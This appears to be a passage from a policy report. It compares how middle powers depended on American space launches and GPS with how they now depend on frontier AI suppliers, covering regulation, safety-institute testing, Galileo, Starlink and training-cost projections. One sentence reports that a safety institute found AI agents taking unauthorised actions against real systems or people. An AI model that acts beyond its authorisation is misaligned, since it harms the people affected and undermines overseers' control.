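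But the principles are not binding, and the United States did not treat them as binding. In an internal memorandum, American officials called them "flawed" and told agencies that the government would not use them to judge launches. The next administration said that American practice was consistent with the principles' overall aim, but did not approve any specific provision. Governments have never revised the principles, although the space committee and the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary technical guidance in 2009.

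Soviet practice changed well before 1992. After Cosmos 954, Soviet engineers added a backup system that could eject the reactor's fuel core, and the Soviet Union launched its last satellite of this type in 1988. Fear of another accident and the publicity it would bring probably did more to change the satellites than the final text did. Canada's campaign may have added to that publicity, but its clearest achievement was getting every committee member to accept a written standard that a future victim could cite.

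### Rules for AI in twenty middle powers

The fullest evidence on what middle powers demand of AI developers comes from Schwab and colleagues. In June and July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and noted where a full search found nothing. They worked from the original texts, partly with AI help, and an outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The study excludes military rules and does not assess compliance.

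It found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Britain has twelve, all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The weakness is clearest in evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding. Schwab and colleagues conclude in their summary that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But their detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding provision that applies to developers. Under that article, companies must make an effort to have high-impact AI verified and certified before they offer it, which is probably too weak to count as a duty to evaluate.

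South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks. Among other conditions, the rule covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, far more than SK Telecom's A.X K1 used, so at present it could apply mainly to foreign developers. Among the jurisdictions in the study, only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

Governments have mostly imposed duties on organisations they already supervise, such as banks, online platforms and their own departments. This can work quickly, because a bank that ignores its regulator's guidance on AI risks trouble at the next inspection even if the guidance is not law. But the regulator cannot change how an American company trains its model. The prohibitions have a similar limit, since 90 of the 127 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. A government can test for a dangerous capability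 before a model is released, but it can punish a forbidden use only after someone has misused the model.

Standards are spreading among middle powers to some extent, though more visibly from the EU than from either supplier state. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none has passed. A Chilean expert described the government's bill there as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. The study may overstate European influence, because its categories draw heavily on the AI Act.

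The experts consulted for the study gave domestic reasons for the small number of binding rules. One attributed Canada's preference for sector-specific rules to a policy of helping companies commercialise AI. In Chile, universities, companies and civil-society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Governments may also be afraid of losing access to American models, but the study does not show this. Kenya and Nigeria have little leverage over American developers, yet they have drafted some of the most demanding rules.

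### What national safety institutes can test

A government that cannot compel a developer to submit a model may still get to test it by agreement. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes who had access to restricted models by early June. Britain's AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company considered too dangerous for general release, and had published its results in April. Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most other governments had no access to either model.

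AISI cannot make the companies change anything. Schwab and colleagues identify evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings. They also cite complaints from independent testers that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. The institutes belong to an international network that shares information about AI risks but is not currently designed for political action. Chatham House wants governments to strengthen the network for use in a crisis.

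In July 2026 AISI publicly reported nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. This is some evidence that an institute that relies on companies' goodwill will still publish bad news, but if an institute withheld a finding to protect its access, there would be no public record of it.

It is harder to tell whether access comes with a demand for stronger or weaker rules. The EU was offered early access although it has the strictest binding rules in the study, and Britain got early access without imposing any binding duty on developers. The EU's large market and the technical reputation of Britain's AISI could explain both cases better than their laws do. The June 2026 directive then shut out foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of their governments' rules.

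The published terms of other AI agreements mostly concern security. The Gulf states, for example, had to keep American chips from unauthorised users, much as Japan had to keep Delta technology from third countries. Any pressure over regulation would probably be for weaker rules, since the Trump administration opposes strict ones, but an access agreement need not mention it.

### Whether dependence spreads standards or silences dependents

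The conditions attached to space technology spread rules about who could have it much more than rules about how to use it safely. AI may spread safety rules better, because a hosted model comes with its supplier's safeguards. When Fable returned in July 2026, its new filter protected users in every country where Anthropic offered the model, and none of their governments had to pass a law. But those governments had no say in the filter, and would have had none if Anthropic had weakened it. Open-weight models spread standards less reliably, since users can remove the safeguards.

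Canada's record suggests that a country can oppose the United States on safety norms while depending on it for access to space. From 1990 to 1992, Canada led the group that resisted American changes to the nuclear principles, while relying on NASA for astronaut flights and the free launch of its first RADARSAT satellite. Two Canadians flew on the Shuttle in 1992, the year the principles were adopted, so any American irritation had no obvious effect on Canada's access. Earlier, Japan had abstained on the Liability Convention two years after accepting the conditions on Delta technology.

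The United States lost little from these disagreements, however, because the principles were not binding and Washington could ignore the parts it disliked. A rule that delayed an American AI model by six months would cost its developer a great deal, and the government that made the rule could expect a much stronger reaction. Canada's complaints also carried weight because Cosmos 954 had fallen on its territory and investigators could trace the debris to one owner. No middle power has yet suffered such a clear-cut AI accident on its own soil.

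The most useful missing evidence is the text of the agreements between safety institutes and developers. It would show whether an institute may publish its findings, how long it has for testing, and whether its government promised anything about regulation. Officials' internal papers would show whether ministers had dropped a safety rule because they feared losing access. Historians have such papers for Symphonie because the American government declassified them, but they may have to wait decades for those on AI. The EU or South Korea could provide an earlier test if either enforces a costly safety duty against an American developer and then tries to keep access to that developer's next model.

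## Where frontier AI differs from rockets

A satellite's owner no longer needs the rocket once the satellite is in orbit, but users of a hosted model need its supplier every day. In June 2026, Fable's users lost access without warning.

This difference strengthens the case for having several suppliers and a fallback at home, because withdrawing a model stops work that people already rely on, while refusing a launch delays a project that has not started. It also makes siding with a supplier state riskier, because that state must keep its promise every day for years rather than approve a single launch. Hosted AI is therefore more like satellite services, such as navigation, internet access and images of the ground, than like launches.

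### GPS and Europe's decision to build Galileo

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone can receive its signals free. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. By then European transport, industry and emergency services were coming to depend on a system that no European government controlled.

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) makes the case for an alternative to GPS. The Commission worried that GPS might change, or that its owner might start charging once users had no alternative and too little time to build one. It also worried that European companies might lose a world market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

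The Commission first explored sharing control, which it thought would be cheapest. It wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a full part in designing and running the system, and fair access for European industry. Washington would cooperate on technical matters but not share control, mainly for military reasons. Russia offered a nearly full partnership based on its own system, GLONASS. The Commission recommended an independent European system that would work alongside GPS, with a significant role for Russia. Russia's main contribution turned out to be launching many of the satellites, and Europe lost access to those launches in 2022.

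American officials also tried to influence Europe's Galileo system. On 1 December 2001, five days before EU transport ministers were due to meet, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to several EU defence ministers about the risks to NATO operations, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* reproduces a note in which the Commission called the American action unjustified but thought the two sides could find a solution. Agence Europe (2001) reported that the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that month that Europe risked becoming a "vassal" if it did not respond to America's much higher spending on space.

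European ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002. Under a June 2004 agreement with the US, Europe adjusted Galileo's signals so that the US could jam them in a war zone without jamming its own military signal. Europe got a system that the US could not switch off, but still had to negotiate its design with the US.

Galileo cost far more than planned and arrived late. In November 2000 the Commission expected it to cost €3.3 billion in total and to enter commercial service in 2008, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). By the end of 2008 Europe had launched no operational satellites, and the estimated cost of development and testing had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. The auditors blamed weak leadership by the Commission, the lack of a strong program manager, and governments that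 delayed decisions to protect their own industries. The Europa rocket failed because of much the same faults.

The Commission had also expected a private operator to pay for much of the system, but the talks stalled in 2007. The auditors called the planned partnership unrealistic. A service that competes with a free one has trouble attracting investors.

Galileo's first services began in December 2016. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* puts the total cost at about $11 billion, roughly three times the 2000 estimate, and reports that completion was then due in 2021, thirteen years late. Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule* attributes the finding on the delay to the French Court of Auditors. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* reports a later audit, which found that the EU had spent around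 €18 billion on Galileo and the Earth-observation program Copernicus but had done too little to get people to use them.

Galileo was still useful despite the delay. GPS kept working for Europeans in the meantime, and a navigation signal accurate to about a metre was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 2008. Most phones now use both systems at once, so each backs up the other. Galileo is good evidence for building an independent alternative where the service changes slowly. It is much weaker evidence for doing so with frontier models, because a model that arrived eight years late would be no substitute for the best ones.

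### Starlink, satellite images and private suppliers

Ukraine has had more direct experience of losing a satellite service. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, on the way to attack Russian warships in Crimea, and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that Musk had decided not to activate the service in that area. He and SpaceX had declined to extend coverage, not withdrawn coverage Ukraine already had, but Ukraine had no way to overrule the decision.

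The US government limited Ukraine's access to satellite images in March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to enter peace talks. Maxar, an American company that supplies many of the images, confirmed that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that shares commercial images. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. European companies also sell satellite images, so Ukraine did not depend entirely on the US service.

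In 2026 another American company, Planet Labs, announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request, though it would release some case by case, such as for urgent missions. The decision affected customers who had no part in the war.

In the 1960s and 1970s, a country that wanted an American launch dealt mainly with NASA and the State Department. A country that wants a frontier model now deals with both a private company and that company's government, and either can refuse. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading labs hold most of the ability to develop new models and much of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. A treaty like Intelsat's would therefore need the cooperation of companies that might prefer to sell without a treaty.

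Private ownership helps countries that side with a supplier state, because the companies want foreign customers and can lobby for them. It also makes it possible to buy shares in the companies, as Bostrom proposes. But Musk's decision shows that good relations with Washington may not be enough. A government that relies on a foreign model for defence also needs an agreement with the company. Gupta recommends contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing service unilaterally during an active conflict and require them to disclose important changes to a model.

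The second of those terms addresses a subtler danger, which Gupta calls a "soft kill switch". A supplier could slow a model's responses, reduce its accuracy or replace it with an older version, and deny having done so. The old limit on civilian GPS was similar, but publicly known. A country with its own evaluation institute is more likely to notice such changes, whichever strategy it chooses.

### A model is easy to copy

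India could fly each of its Russian cryogenic engines only once, so when they ran out, it needed more engines or its own design. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can use it indefinitely and copy it to as many machines as it can afford. Space launch has never had an equivalent, so a fallback is much cheaper in AI than it was in space.

The user of an open-weight model can also change it. Gupta compares foreign AI targeting systems to the French Rafale fighters that India bought. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French authorisation to add its own weapons. But a defence ministry can retrain an open-weight model for a new task without asking the developer.

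Copying also helps countries that want to build their own models, since distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) does not require that model's weights. A country that bought satellite launches could not learn to build rockets by watching them fly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train.

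However, distillation requires access to the stronger model, and the leading labs have good reason to prevent distillation. Supplier states also have a reason to be stricter about sharing model weights than about providing launches, since they cannot take back a copy of the weights.

### The catch-up calculation

Rocket technology changed slowly enough for old designs to stay useful. In 1975 the United States limited Japan to launcher technology from 1969, but that was still good enough to help Japan reach geostationary orbit in 1977. GPT-3 is now about as old as that technology was in 1975, and few people would choose it for any serious task.

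Ariane took a little over six years from approval to its first flight. Suppose several governments start a frontier AI program of that length and fix its budget at what one frontier training run costs today. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor *g* each year, a single run will cost *g*⁶ times the program's budget by the time the program ends.

Epoch AI's *Rising costs training frontier AI models* estimated *g* at 2.4, based on 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Since 2.4⁶ is about 191, the budget would end up roughly 190 times too small. With the newest estimate of 3.5, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it would be about 1,840 times too small. A rough check supports the higher figure. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows fivefold each year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which implies that costs grow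 about 3.4-fold.

Other measures give quite different growth rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that total compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, although this includes serving customers as well as training. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. That figure also comes from Epoch AI's data, but it may miss recent runs whose costs companies have kept secret.

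| What is growing | Growth per year | Multiple after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive known run, 2023–2026 | About 2 times | About 60 |
| Training cost, older Epoch AI estimate | 2.4 times | About 190 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | About 730 |
| Training cost, newest Epoch AI estimate | 3.5 times | About 1,840 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | About 4,100 |

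The larger multiples probably cannot last for six years. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, a training run that costs $300 million now would cost about $550 billion in six years, more than Leicht's entire project. Epoch AI expects the trend to continue through 2030, and four years of growth at that rate would multiply costs by 150. But even the slowest rate in the table would ruin a program that planned its spending as Ariane's governments did.

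Shorter programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. In that time, at Epoch AI's newest rate, the cost of a frontier training run rises roughly twelvefold. This is a strong argument against trying to match the frontier with a fixed budget, because a project would need to raise its spending almost as fast as the leaders do.

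### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The cost of matching a given model falls quickly, even as the cost of matching the newest one rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several estimates and finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. One of these estimates, for running open-weight models on graduate-level science questions, is a 3.2-fold fall per year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8.

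Other researchers think that training efficiency improves faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the gain may come from better training data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, which is arguably the right measure for a country trying to catch up.

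If methods improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.49 times, the fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) each year as the year before. After six years it buys about 8,000 times as much as at the start. The frontier's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (five times the compute and three times the efficiency), so it reaches that level after about 3.3 years. The program would therefore finish with a model about 2.7 years behind the frontier. With efficiency gains of twofold or tenfold a year, the lag would be about 3.2 or 1.9 years.

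A budget 1,840 times too small thus produces a model two or three years behind, which sounds much less hopeless. This estimate is optimistic for the follower because it assumes that new methods reach everyone at once. Epoch AI also notes that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, which would make the lag longer. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, but their developers have not kept their budgets fixed.

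Prices for running models show the same split. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on three sets of test questions between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The fall in price is slower than the drops of 9 to 900 times a year in Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, partly because *The Price of Progress* counted the extra text that newer models produce while reasoning.

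The price of a given level of AI capability falls each year, which mainly helps countries that want a fallback or a national model that trails the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models already offered the best value at low and medium prices in November 2025. Countries that side with a supplier state could keep their access to the best models but be unable to afford to use them widely.

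### AI that helps to build AI

A rocket does not help engineers design the next rocket, but AI already helps its developers write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of work on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This is indirect evidence of a speed-up at one project, and it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

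The larger question is whether AI's help with research could compound. In researchers' models, this depends on how much software progress a given increase in research effort yields. If the yield is above a certain threshold, each improvement makes the AI systems doing the research better or more numerous by enough to bring the next improvement sooner, and progress accelerates. Otherwise, the feedback dies out. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow the process, as could the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results.

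Strong feedback would hurt followers most, including a joint project that started late. The leading labs could use their best models internally before selling them, so even a customer with guaranteed access would lack the tools that kept the supplier ahead. Middle powers would be wise to bargain early, while the supplier still needs foreign land, power and chip-making machines. Weak feedback would make it easier for trailing models to compete, especially if rivals could quickly copy each new method.

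### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published a matrix in October 2026 that combines two of these uncertainties: how fast the frontier advances, and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones (the "frontier premium"). The matrix has four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few companies turn huge amounts of compute into much better models, prevent rivals from distilling them and keep their methods secret. The US government has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get very little. Winter-Levy and colleagues think some middle powers' best option would then be a place in the supply chain that the United States cannot easily do without.

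The names of the other scenarios suggest that "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large premium, "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small premium, and "Adopt for Advantage" combines slow progress with a small premium. The space cases and the four strategies can then be placed as follows.

| Scenario | Progress and premium | Closest space case | Strategy with the strongest case |
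|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Commercial launches in the 1990s | Several suppliers |
| Transform or Die | Fast, small | None | Several suppliers, with a fallback that the country updates often |
| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Symphonie; GPS before Galileo | Building, alone or together, or a share of control |
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | Starlink in Ukraine, in part | Siding with a supplier state and bargaining with chokepoints |

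Launches were very valuable in the 1960s and 1970s because the alternative to a superpower's rocket was usually no satellite at all. Technology advanced slowly enough that Ariane and Galileo were still useful when they entered service. By the 1990s a satellite owner could choose among American, European, Russian and Chinese launchers. Britain's policy of buying launches made sense in that market, though it had looked risky in 1971.

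Starlink fits Chokepoint World only partly. SpaceX expanded it quickly, and Ukraine had no equal substitute in 2022, but a rival network can be useful without continuing to improve as fast as frontier AI. The Transform or Die box is empty because space technology has rarely combined rapid change with cheap alternatives nearly as good as the best. The space record therefore has the most evidence about slow progress, where building late can still be worthwhile, and the least about the conditions AI now seems to be in.

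It is less clear which of the two fast scenarios fits AI better. The short lag of open-weight models points to a small premium, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a model three months behind trails by 3.5 points instead of 1.5. If AI speeds up its own development, the same three months would leave a country even further behind, and the world could move towards Chokepoint World with no increase in the lag.
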